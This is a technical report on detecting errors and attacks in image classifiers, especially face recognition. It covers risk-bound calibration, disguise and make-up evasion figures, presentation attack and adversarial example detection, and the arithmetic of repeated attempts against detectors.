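4. Use the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping the bound below the target. If no threshold qualifies, the system has no guarantee and should not decide anything by itself.

The bound is easiest to see when there are no mistakes. If the true error rate among accepted images is r, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n of them is (1 − r)^n. For r = 1/1,000 and n = 2,995, this chance is just under 5%. An operator who sees about 3,000 accepted images without a mistake can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If there are mistakes, the operator needs more images to make the same claim:

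| Mistakes among accepted images | Accepted images needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

These numbers are for a single threshold. Correcting for Gogulapati's 315 combinations raises the number of images that must be tested without a mistake from about 3,000 to about 8,700. *Learn then Test* (2021) also treats the choice among thresholds as a set of statistical tests.

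The detector in the worked case made 10 mistakes in 6,870 accepted images, an observed selective risk of 0.15%. If the operator fixed the threshold beforehand, they could claim with 95% confidence only that the true risk is below about 0.25%. A system needs a true error rate of about one in 4,300 to have even a 50% chance of getting through 3,000 accepted images without a mistake. A system must therefore be several times better than its target to have a good chance of passing such a test.

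Small calibration sets also reduce coverage. With a target error rate of 5% and 1,000 calibration images, Gogulapati's best threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images, of which 2.05% were misclassified. A looser threshold might well have met the target, but the calibration set was too small to prove it. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores he tried had no threshold that could be shown to meet the target.

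The theorem in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) is that the true selective risk is below the target with probability at least 95% over the choice of calibration images. This does not mean that each accepted decision has a 95% chance of being right. The bound also does not limit how many cases the system will pass to staff. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) provides a guarantee that covers the acceptance rate as well as the risk.

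The bound applies to the average accepted case, so the error rate for one group can be much higher. For example, if a group makes up 2% of accepted cases and the system is wrong on 5% of that group's cases but makes no other mistakes, the overall error rate is only one in 1,000. To guarantee a rate for each group, the operator needs about 3,000 accepted images from each group without a mistake.

Everything here assumes that calibration images and future images are independent draws from the same population. Three thousand video frames of 30 people provide far fewer than 3,000 independent cases. Images from last summer may not represent those taken this winter, when people wear scarves and the light is poor.

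Jaeger and colleagues used Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to set thresholds for ConfidNet with a target risk of 15%. The risk stayed within the target on new images of the same kind, but rose above it as the researchers damaged the images more. Thresholds set with a stricter confidence level kept the risk within the target under more damage.

Ordinary changes of location can be just as damaging. In the same study, a classifier for tissue slides was 94.0% accurate on familiar sources and 73.9% on unfamiliar ones, and the AURC of its MSP rose from 0.010 to 0.143. Operators can reduce this risk by calibrating on images taken with the same cameras and in the same seasons as in actual use, and by recalibrating when something changes. This does not help against someone who deliberately changes their appearance after calibration.

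## What can serve as a warning sign for a face match?

A face recognition system has no class probabilities for a detector to use, because the people it looks for were not classes in its training. Its only built-in confidence score is the similarity score.

An operator can compute a substitute maximum softmax probability (MSP) by treating every enrolled person as a class, adding one more class for "nobody on the list", and applying softmax to the similarity scores. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) tested this in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* on IJB-C, a public collection of faces from photographs and video. They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how quickly a system's results improve as staff remove its most doubtful decisions. Removing decisions at random gives 0, and removing them in the best possible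 order gives 1. With the threshold set so that one stranger in ten produced a match, the substitute MSP had a PRR of 0.75, compared with 0.72 for the distance between the similarity score and the threshold, so softmax added very little.

Other classifier methods need data that a gallery doesn't contain. CANARY looks for the 100th nearest image of the predicted class, but a watchlist may hold only one photograph of each person. SPARDACUS needs known mistakes for every class, so it would need past mistakes for every person on the watchlist.

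### How far the similarity score can go

A score just above or just below the threshold is an obvious reason for a second look. How many disguised people end up in that zone depends on the disguise. Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues, in *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited*, collected web pictures of make-up artists who had made themselves look like somebody else. Compared with the artist's bare face, such a picture tests evasion, and compared with the target's face, it tests impersonation. These are the scores from a commercial system of about 2021, on a scale from 0 to 1:

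| Pair of photographs | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, no make-up | 0.730 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Same person, everyday make-up in one | 0.407 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Impersonator and target | 0.127 | 0.596 | 0.928 |
| Artist with and without the disguise | 0.000 | 0.214 | 0.947 |
| Two different people | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.933 |

At a threshold that lets through one false match in 1,000, this system and an open ArcFace model each accepted about 69% of the impersonators. The FAÇADE volunteers never succeeded as often, but they were amateurs, and the artists had chosen to post these pictures to show off their skill. Some of the artists passed for a person of the other sex.

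An operator can still detect most of these impersonators from the score. None of the roughly 9,000 same-person pairs without make-up scored below 0.73, so an operator could accept matches above the threshold but flag any that score below 0.73. This would flag the average impersonator, but also some honest people in everyday make-up. The pairs without make-up were easy to match, though. Old or poor photographs would lower honest people's scores, so more of them would be flagged.

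Evaders are harder to catch this way. The ArcFace model gave 59% of the disguised artists a score that only one pair of strangers in 100 reaches, but the commercial system did so for just 29%. In a one-to-one check, such a score would be a reason to suspect that the apparent stranger is the right person in disguise. It is no use on a long watchlist, because ordinary passers-by also score that high against someone on the list.

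### Image quality

A score's distance from the threshold does not show why the score is low. If the picture is blurred or badly lit, an empty result from a watchlist search is weak evidence that the person is not on the list. An image quality score can flag such pictures.

The international standard for face image quality, ISO/IEC 29794-5, came out in final form in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool*. The previous edition dated from 2010, according to eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs shared border and migration databases. Anyone can calculate the new standard's scores with OFIQ, free software described on the page *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)* from BSI, Germany's federal office for information security.

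OFIQ gives each image an overall score, a whole number from 0 to 100 that predicts how well face recognition will work on it. It also scores capture-related properties, such as sharpness and lighting, and subject-related properties, such as pose, expression and anything that hides part of the face. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (2026) counts ten capture-related measures and notes that OFIQ's developers dropped two others, both about the distribution of brightness, because they did not improve face recognition.

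The individual scores can help determine what to do next. *Face Image Quality Assessment* explains that they can provide feedback to the person in front of the camera or to staff. For example, a gate can prompt a traveller to step back into the light. A street camera has no way to give people instructions, but its system could report "could not decide" instead of an empty list when a score is low.

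An image's quality doesn't indicate who is in it. A sharp, well-lit, frontal picture of a man in a wig and a false beard should score well, at least if the beard doesn't count as covering his face. A quality score also doesn't take the gallery into account, so it can't pick out a clear photograph of a lookalike. In Erlygin and colleagues' test, a quality estimate alone had a PRR of 0.31, compared with 0.72 for the distance from the threshold.

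### Embeddings that carry their own uncertainty

That quality estimate came from a probabilistic face embedding. An ordinary embedding is a single point. A probabilistic embedding adds an estimate of how precisely the network can place the face. In one version, called SCF, the embedding is a cloud on the surface of a sphere:

p(z) = C(κ) × exp(κ μ · z)

Here μ is the centre of the cloud, z is any position on the sphere, κ measures how tightly the cloud gathers around its centre, and C(κ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A clear photograph gets a larger κ, and so a tighter cloud, than a blurred one.

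Erlygin and colleagues combine this estimate with the positions of the enrolled faces in a method called MPRisk. It first calculates the probability P₀ that the face belongs to nobody in the gallery, and a probability for each enrolled person. The risk then depends on what the system decided:

- If the system named someone, it may be wrong because the person isn't enrolled, with probability P₀, or because the face belongs to a different enrolled person.
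- If the system named nobody, it is wrong with probability 1 − P₀.

Suppose the system names a man, and MPRisk gives him a probability of 0.90, with 0.07 for "not enrolled" and 0.03 for all the other records together. The decision then has a 10% chance of being wrong.

This calculation has a blind spot. If a listed man's picture is so poor that its embedding lands far from every record, P₀ may be 0.999. The system then rejects him with an apparent error risk of one in 1,000, exactly as it would reject a stranger. MPRisk therefore adds a penalty for rejected faces:

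penalty = P₀ × N

N is close to 0 when the cloud is dense and rises to 1 when it covers the whole sphere. For a sharp picture of a stranger, N might be 0.01, which leaves the penalty near zero. For the ruined picture of the listed man, it might be 0.6, so the system flags the rejection.

The final score is a weighted sum of the penalty and the three error risks, with weights that the developer tunes on labelled images. These are the results on IJB-C at three thresholds, by the share of strangers who produce a match:

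| PRR of | 5% of strangers | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality estimate alone | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Distance from the threshold | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| MPRisk, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| MPRisk, tuned weights | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from tuning the weights of the three ordinary risks. Adding the penalty for diffuse rejections raised the PRR by at most 0.01 on the two face collections. With equal weights, the many small risks on rejected faces outweigh everything else, and MPRisk does much worse than the plain distance.

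The gain also shrinks as the threshold gets stricter, from 0.25 at the loosest setting to 0.03 at the strictest. Even the strictest setting wrongly matches strangers about 15,000 times as often as London's cameras do. At a setting like London's, nearly all the mistakes are failures to recognise enrolled people, and MPRisk was somewhat worse on those than scores based on the threshold. The tests also assumed that half of all faces belong to enrolled people, whereas cameras in Western Australia correctly picked out about one face in 4,900.

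Erlygin and colleagues designed the penalty for corrupted images, but a sharp picture of a wanted man in a good disguise isn't corrupted. The network would probably give the picture a dense cloud, and MPRisk would then treat the man as a clearly photographed stranger.

### Detecting masks and make-up

A separate detector can look for a disguise rather than judge the match. This is a form of presentation attack detection, and make-up is one of the harder attacks to detect because it may change only part of the face.

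*Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (April 2026) describes a two-stage detector. First, a network examines the whole face, and a heat map shows which areas most influenced its answer. Seven smaller networks then each examine one region: the forehead, the nose, each eye, each cheek, and the mouth and chin. The heat map determines how much weight each region's result gets, so a false nose can count heavily even if the rest of the face is untouched. A final network makes the decision.

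On pictures of people it had not trained on, the detector missed 6.84% of the disguises and wrongly flagged 11.10% of ordinary faces. An earlier general-purpose detector got about 14% of each wrong. The detector's success may be partly due to where the pictures came from. The disguises came from the web and make-up artists' Instagram pages, while some of the ordinary faces came from Flickr and a celebrity dataset, so a network could learn differences between the sources as well as signs of make-up.

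This setting produces too many false alarms for a street camera. On the 1.38 million faces in the Western Australian trial, an 11.10% false alarm rate would produce about 153,000 flags. A 1% rate would still produce about 13,800, or 138 per deployment, which is about as much work as reviewing every face that reaches the one-in-a-million level.

The developers tested the detector at 1% on SiW-Mv2, a public collection of attack videos. It caught every make-up impersonation and 92% of cosmetic disguises, but only 43% of transparent masks and 25% of silicone masks. These results are for kinds of attack that the detector had trained on. The developers also found that blur, poor light and compression caused errors, because they hide the fine skin texture that the detector relies on. Street cameras produce many such pictures.

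A mask detector can also conflict with the aim of recognising people whose appearance has changed. The system in *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection* (Pararajasingham, 2026) uses one decision for both tasks. It compares a new picture with the enrolled faces, names the closest person if the resemblance is good enough, and otherwise calls the picture fake. Accepting a weaker resemblance should help a user who has grown a beard, but it also helps a fraudster who holds up a photograph.

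Pararajasingham compared five versions, each of which described the image differently. The version that used raw pixels spotted 58 of 60 photographs held up to the camera but recognised only 26 of 37 people whose appearance had changed. The version that used edge directions spotted 55 of the photographs and recognised 35 of the 37 people. It also recognised 43 of 50 faces in the dark, compared with 19 for raw pixels.

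The edge version caught three fewer of the 60 fake photographs but recognised nine more people, and the difference of three photographs could be chance. All five versions used hand-designed image features instead of a modern network, and the system had enrolled only 115 people. A modern system can avoid much of the conflict between recognising people and detecting fakes by using a separate model for each.

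### Several photographs of the same person

People see through disguises much better when they know the person. Noyes and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the network that had failed on about half of the evasion pairs, running two further experiments on the FAÇADE photographs. Each volunteer supplied about 20 everyday pictures with different hairstyles, lighting and expressions, and no deliberate disguise.

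In the first of these experiments, they replaced the embedding of the volunteer's profile photograph with the average embedding of several everyday pictures. With 20 pictures, accuracy on evasion pairs rose to 65%, or about 17 of 26 people. Accuracy on pairs of different people who looked alike fell as more pictures were added to the average. Averaging makes the system accept a wider range of appearances as one person, including those of some lookalikes.

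The other experiment also trained the system on what distinguished each person. For each of the 26 volunteers, Noyes and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that finds the widest gap between two groups, to separate that volunteer's pictures from everybody else's. A new photograph then got 26 scores, one for its resemblance to each volunteer, and the system compared two photographs by comparing their scores.

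| Method | Pictures per person | Accuracy on evasion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Profile photograph only | 1 | about 50% |
| Average embedding | 20 | 65% |
| SVM | 3 | 60.77% |
| SVM | 20 | 71.54% |

The SVMs beat averaging on evasion by fewer than two people out of 26. Their main advantage is that accuracy on the other pairs, including lookalikes, stayed high. The experiment favoured the SVMs because each had to separate one person from only 25 others. A police force would have to separate each wanted person from thousands, and it may not have 20 pictures of each of them.

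When a gallery holds several pictures of a person, the others can help check a match. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) looked at where the top candidate's other photographs rank in the search results. If the candidate is the right person, those photographs should also rank near the top. If the candidate came first because of a similar beard or the same lighting, they may rank hundreds of places lower.

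One detector is a small network that takes the ranks of three more photographs of the top candidate and decides whether the person searched for is in the gallery. To train it, every search was run twice, once with the person's own pictures in the gallery and once without. On mugshots of Black men, it was right 97.74% of the time, compared with 71.35% for a score threshold and 87.12% for CAFace, a method that merges several pictures into one embedding.

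The comparison with the threshold makes the detector look better than it is. Bhatta and colleagues set the threshold so that one search in 10,000 would give a false positive, so nearly all of its errors were misses. The detector's accuracy figure combines misses and false positives. If the detector's errors split evenly between the two, about one in 44 people who weren't in the gallery would still pass as a genuine match. That rate is far too high for an automatic alert, and would produce about 31,000 wrong flags on a street camera like Western Australia's.

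Checking where the top candidate's other pictures rank could be more useful in an investigative search. A warning that they rank far down would give the examiner a reason to stop before anyone put the candidate in a line-up. The wanted man's identical twin would probably pass the check, since the twin's other pictures would also resemble the wanted man.

On faces with sunglasses, the check was right about 95% of the time with AdaFace, a better face network, and 73% to 75% of the time with the older FaceNet. It could help against light disguises. If a man in sunglasses scores below the alert threshold but all four of his stored photographs take the top four places, he is probably on the list. A disguise good enough to put another person's record first would leave no such pattern. On pictures shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, the check with FaceNet was close to guessing. The largest group in these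 tests had about 4,500 people, so the results may not hold for a gallery of millions.

### Honest people with unusual faces

Several of these signals respond to anything unusual about a face, whatever the reason. The quality measures in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025) include whether the eyes are visible, the mouth is closed and something covers the face. A woman in a face veil, a patient in a medical mask and a man whose facial paralysis keeps his mouth open can all score badly without trying to hide their identity. A make-up detector may also react to scars, skin grafts or the cosmetics used to cover them.

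A detector can flag the same people repeatedly. If a gate flags 2% of travellers, and one traveller in 100 has a feature that always triggers the detector, that 1% receives half of the flags. Those travellers go to the desk on every trip, while everyone else goes about once in 99 trips. The overall rate of 2% would look acceptable despite this difference.

The April 2026 make-up detector's results have the same gap, since the 11.10% is a single figure for all ordinary faces. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) did break the standard's quality measures down by age, gender and skin tone, but not by facial difference or religious dress. The researchers became more confident about using the measures to issue documents, but also identified particular measures that need work to reduce bias.

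Operators can reduce the burden by responding differently to different signals. A retake can fix a capture fault such as poor light, but it can't remove a scar, so a second automatic attempt would only delay an honest person. At a gate, the system can also check whether the stored photograph shows the same feature. A scar that appears in both pictures isn't a sign of disguise and may help confirm who the traveller is. A watchlist camera can't make that check for a passer-by who isn't on the list, because it has no stored photograph of them.

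## Can a flag be trusted when someone is trying to avoid it?

Most tests of misclassification detectors use mistakes that nobody intended, such as a wrong label on a blurred photograph. An opponent can cause a mistake deliberately by trying several disguises and reusing the one that works.

A detection rate is an average over one mixture of mistakes. If a test has 1,000 mistakes, 900 caused by poor photographs and 100 by disguises, a detector that catches 891 of the first group and 59 of the second has a detection rate of 95%. Against people who always come in disguise, the same detector catches 59% of mistakes, and fewer if they know which disguises it misses. Threshold guarantees also fail here because they too depend on the mixture of mistakes.

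NIST's digital identity guidelines, which US agencies use for online services, set separate limits for errors that happen by chance and errors that impostors deliberately cause. A face system may falsely match at most one in 10,000 "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face. For impostors who present a fake, the guidelines recommend an acceptance rate below 7%. A system could meet both limits and still accept impostors with fakes almost 700 times as often as zero-effort ones.

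### Trying again until no flag appears

If a detector catches 95% of mistakes and the attempts are independent, the chance that it catches all of n mistakes is 0.95^n. The chance of at least one miss in ten tries is

1 − 0.95^10 = 1 − 0.599 ≈ 0.40

| Detection rate | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |
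| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

The table assumes that every attempt fools the face system. If a disguise succeeds only one time in five, a detector that catches 95% of mistakes misses one on 1% of attempts, so the correct odds are in the 99% row.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Someone who wears the same mask in the same light shows the detector nearly the same picture each time and will usually get the same result. In the extreme case, where one mask in 20 always passes and the rest always fail, ten tries with one mask have a 5% chance of success, while ten different masks have a 40% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal and improves the next disguise can do better than 40%.

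Retrying is only attractive if failure has few consequences. A thief can spend all evening at home trying to unlock a stolen phone. Police may stop a wanted man if a street camera flags him, so he has to get past the camera every time. If each pass has an independent 20% chance of triggering an alert, his chance of getting through ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Independence is doubtful here too, because a disguise that lowers his match score today will probably lower it tomorrow.

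### Why detecting a manipulated image is nearly as hard as reading it

Some opponents alter the image file instead of their face. An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting such a change is nearly as hard as classifying the image correctly despite it, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

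The theorem concerns a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust on an image, out to a distance ε, if it classifies the original correctly and never gives a wrong answer on any altered version within ε. It may refuse the altered versions. From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never refuses and is right on every altered version within ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives an answer, use that.
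2. If it refuses, search all the images within ε/2 of the incoming one for an image that the detector accepts.
3. Output the detector's answer for that image. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose ε is 8 and an attacker has moved a picture of a cat by a distance of 4. If the detector rejects the altered picture, the search looks within 4 of it for a picture the detector accepts. It always finds one, because the original is such a picture. Any picture it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong answer within that distance, so the output must be "cat". The same result holds in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

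The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 values. Even if each value could only rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, the number of candidate images would have about 18,000 digits. A search need not check them all, but no known efficient method is guaranteed to find an accepted image for an ordinary deep network.

The theorem is more useful for checking claims about detection. The classifier it constructs needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Tramèr therefore argues that a claim to detect changes of size ε deserves as much doubt as a claim to classify correctly under changes of size ε/2.

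The results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one detector's claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best real classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke a number of them.

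The theorem allows for good detectors, but a very good one would also amount to a breakthrough in classification, unless extra computation at decision time turns out to help. The factor of two is also an advantage for detection. Among defences with mathematically proven robustness, the best classifier that Tramèr cites kept 39% accuracy under changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, while a detector kept 37% under changes of up to 8.

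The theorem also covers every possible change within the distance, whereas a real opponent has to find one that works. The proof requires a distance measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure of a sticker or patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't meet this requirement, so the proof doesn't apply to patches. It doesn't directly apply to wigs or false beards either.

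The theorem does apply to small pixel changes to a face photograph. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) treats two face images as a single input with two possible answers, "same person" or "different people", which makes comparing them an ordinary classification task.

### A competition with unfamiliar attacks

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on manipulated face images that the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) held in 2025. In the detection track, entrants had to tell clean images from manipulated ones. They could train only on material the organisers supplied, which consisted of celebrity and news photographs with examples of ten kinds of attack.

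The final test used a hidden set of good-quality pictures similar to visa photographs. The organisers applied four kinds of attack to them, three of which were not among the ten. These are the results of the best four of the five published entries:

| Entry | Manipulated images missed | Clean images flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 |
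| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 |

The fifth entry flagged nothing. BioLab's winning network learned to recognise each of the ten known attacks separately and then added up the ten scores. The second BioLab entry used nearly the same network and ranked the images almost as well, but it flagged five times as many clean ones. Much of that difference probably comes from the cut-off for flagging an image, which is hard to set without having seen the images.

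The hardest attack, a grid of black lines across the face, was also the crudest. Team-Roma's AUROC on it was only 0.773, although any border officer would notice the grid at once.

These are excellent scores on mostly unfamiliar attacks, but the organisers made the attacks in advance and did not adjust any image to get past an entrant's detector. They used a publicly available ArcFace model as a stand-in for the target. The attacks were also edits to image files, so the results matter more for selfies uploaded to prove identity than for someone wearing a wig on the street.

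### What changes when the opponent adapts

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested both situations. Their detector compares an image with 70 general text descriptions and looks for an unusual pattern of similarities. These are its AUROCs on two sets of ordinary photographs, averaged over two kinds of attack:

| Manipulated images | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
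|---|---|---|
| Same kind of attack as in training | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| A kind of attack absent from training | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Attack optimised against the detector | 77.8% | 82.8% |

The detector's score fell by about six points against an unfamiliar attack and by 16 to 22 points against an attack aimed at the detector itself. The four older detectors in the same comparison did worse, averaging between 65% and 75% against attacks aimed at them. The November 2026 survey *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* reports that attackers can bypass many detection schemes, and that schemes from object recognition often fail when applied to face verification.

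Training the classifier to withstand manipulation is an alternative, but it can make the flag less reliable. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a classifier may get more manipulated images right yet become worse at ranking its decisions by confidence, which can raise the error rate among the decisions it accepts. More encouragingly, *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses Tramèr's results to show that a classifier needs less training data to become robust if it can both abstain and learn from the images it has to classify.

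An opponent may also attack the warning or the model. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that someone can manipulate confidence scores without changing the decisions. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) showed that a tampered face recognition model can fail on chosen people while working almost normally for everyone else. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal either attack.

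### Independent checks

If two detectors each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. An opponent who tries ten times then has about a 2.5% chance of success, compared with 40% against one detector. If the same disguise fools both, the second detector adds no protection against it. Two networks that process the same photograph are likely to miss the same attacks, so adding a different kind of camera, such as one that measures depth, should help more. A depth camera would show that a printed photograph is flat, but it would not detect make-up on a real face.

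The US Department of Homeland Security has tested 18 commercial systems that check whether the face in front of a camera is live. Six were active systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 were passive. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one passive system, from Paravision, met the test's threshold for missed attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks, which would give an attacker about a 16% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent tries. One active system missed no attacks but turned away 6% of genuine users.

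The supplier Aware entered both types. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, the company says its active system stopped all the attacks in classes A and B, and its passive system stopped all those in class C. Used together, each could stop attacks that the other misses. But users would have to pass both checks, and if each check independently rejected 5% of them by mistake, nearly 10% would fail at least one.

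The most independent check doesn't use the face. NIST allows face recognition for logging in only together with a physical item, such as a security key, which a disguise doesn't supply. At passport gates the passport is that item, but a watchlist camera can't ask passers-by for anything.

### Checks the opponent cannot rehearse

Making a check random so that an opponent can't prepare for it can backfire. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of a defence that adds noise to many copies of an image and lets the classifier vote on them. One version used new random noise each time, and the other always used the same noise. When an attacker kept resubmitting the same picture, the random version got steadily worse and the fixed version did not change.

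If the system adds fresh noise to a picture each time it is submitted, an attacker can keep resubmitting the same picture until it gets through. A picture with a 5% chance on each attempt has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once in ten. If the noise is fixed for each picture, resubmitting doesn't help, because the picture either always gets through or never does.

Randomness did help in their other tests. Against attacks optimised with full knowledge of the defence, one method kept 88% accuracy with random noise but only 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised accuracy to 83%, which recovered most of the benefit of random noise. An operator could secretly assign each person one of a few checks and use that same check every time.

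Secrecy works better in testing than at a gate. Zhang and Sun's test suite can draw its images using a secret random seed, which stops developers from tuning a system to the test. At a gate, an attacker learns something about the checks every time it opens or stays shut. They learn much less from a street camera, but they can practise on similar software at home. In the second track of the IJCB contest, entrants built face recognition systems to resist attack. The organisers tested these with two kinds of evasion that they had optimised on a stand-in model, which beat the winning system 14% and 41% of the time.

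### Limits on attempts

NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has a good enough check for fake faces. After that, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and the system must switch off face login after 50 failures, or 100 with the check.

These limits do little against a prepared impostor. With a 7% chance of success on each independent try, ten tries give about a 52% chance. Another 90 tries would take about 45 minutes and make success almost certain. The impostor would still need the victim's physical key, which is better protection than the limits. NIST describes these limits as upper bounds, and agencies may set lower ones.

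To keep the total risk below 1% over ten independent tries, the detector would have to catch about 99.9% of attacks. If an attacker gets only one try, a detector that catches 95% of attacks leaves a 5% risk. A passport gate can come close to this limit by sending a traveller to an officer after a single flag, although an attacker with several stolen passports gets a try with each. Street systems can't limit tries because they don't know who is trying.

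### Is it enough to raise the opponent's costs?

No lock stops every burglar, and a detector may be worth having if it makes most opponents give up. An attempt pays off on average if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of succeeding and c is the cost of trying, including the risk of arrest. If success is worth £10,000 and the detector misses 5% of attacks, trying pays as long as an attempt costs less than £500. If the detector misses only 1%, the figure falls to £100.

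This argument is convincing at a border, where an impostor who fails may go to prison. It is much weaker for an account that someone can attack from home, because each try carries almost no risk or expense. It also fails against a person who values success far more than money, such as a terrorist. Finally, it overlooks copying, since a person who finds a disguise that works can tell others, who then need only the make-up and can skip the failed attempts.

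## How fast must a warning come in gates, cars and clinics?

A warning is useful only if it arrives before the wrong decision takes effect, and some systems allow much more time than others. A passport gate can stay shut while a detector runs, but a car that has missed a pedestrian keeps moving towards them.

A detector's running time depends mostly on how many times it passes an image through a network. The examples below assume 20 milliseconds per pass, a round number for illustration.

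### The time available

At a passport gate, a warning must come within about a second. Guidelines from Frontex (2015), the EU's border agency, recommend that the software take at most one second to capture and prepare a frame, and at most one more to compare the face with the passport photograph. Fifty passes through the network would fit into one second. Some checks can start earlier, because reading the passport's chip may take up to eight seconds. During that time the gate can look for a mask if the traveller is already facing the camera.

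No police force seems to have published a time limit for alerts from its live facial recognition cameras, but walking pace gives a rough one. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about 14 seconds to reach officers 20 metres beyond the camera. In London, according to The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, the alert goes to an officer in a control van, and officers on the street then approach the person. The officers need most of the 14 seconds to do this, so a second of computing makes little difference.

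The deadline is much tighter when the system misses a wanted person. The UK government (2025) says in a public guide that police immediately delete the biometric data of anyone who isn't on the watchlist. In practice, that means anyone the software doesn't match, including a listed person in a good disguise. A detector for missed people would have to finish before the deletion, or police would have to keep every face for a few seconds longer. Those extra seconds would be enough for most detectors, but keeping the faces would weaken a rule that protects the public.

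A car has the least time. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres a second, so one pass uses 0.28 metres of road and ten passes in a row use 2.8 metres. Suppose the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which brings it to a stop in 12.1 metres, and a pedestrian is standing exactly that far ahead. If the car brakes at once, it just stops in time. If it brakes 2.8 metres later, it reaches the pedestrian at

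√(2 × 8 × 2.8) ≈ 6.7 metres a second

or about 24 km/h.

The car can make its normal decisions while the detector is still running. If its vision system recognises the pedestrian, the car brakes straight away. It loses the 2.8 metres only when the vision system has missed someone and the warning is the only reason to brake.

Hospitals usually have hours to report on a scan. NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times* (2023) allows four hours for an emergency patient's CT or MRI scan, 24 hours for a non-urgent inpatient's and 28 days for a routine outpatient's. At 20 milliseconds per pass, ten passes over each of 500 images in a CT scan would take 100 seconds. Ultrasound is an exception, because NHS England expects the report at the time of the examination.

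### What detectors cost to run

The detectors that need the least computation, such as the maximum softmax probability (MSP), use output the classifier has already produced, so they add negligible delay even in a car.

A small extra network can also add little computation. In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (2022), Scholz, Hauer and colleagues tested two such monitors. Their monitor for pictures of clothing had 26,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, compared with 100,000 for the classifier. Their monitor for German traffic signs had 85,000, as many as the classifier, so it roughly doubled the computation. Both monitors take only the image as input, so they can run at the same time as the classifier.

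At one setting, the clothing monitor rejected 37% of the images, which cut the error rate from 12.0% on all images to 3.3% on those it accepted. It did this partly by rejecting most of the images in some categories, accepting only 111 of 1,000 coats and 227 of 1,000 shirts. A traffic sign monitor that did the same would be little help with the signs that are hard to classify.

Searching stored examples is limited more by memory than by time. For a class with 1,200 stored images, CANARY's search needs about 300,000 multiplications, while one pass through the network it monitors needs billions. Searching the whole training set would be much slower, though still usually quicker than a second pass through the network.

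Methods that run the model repeatedly take the longest. The consistency score from *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, which compares each image with six altered copies, takes 8 to 15 times as long as a single pass. If a pass takes 20 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 to 4.2 metres before the score is ready. A graphics processor can shorten the delay by running several copies in parallel, but this needs more hardware and power.

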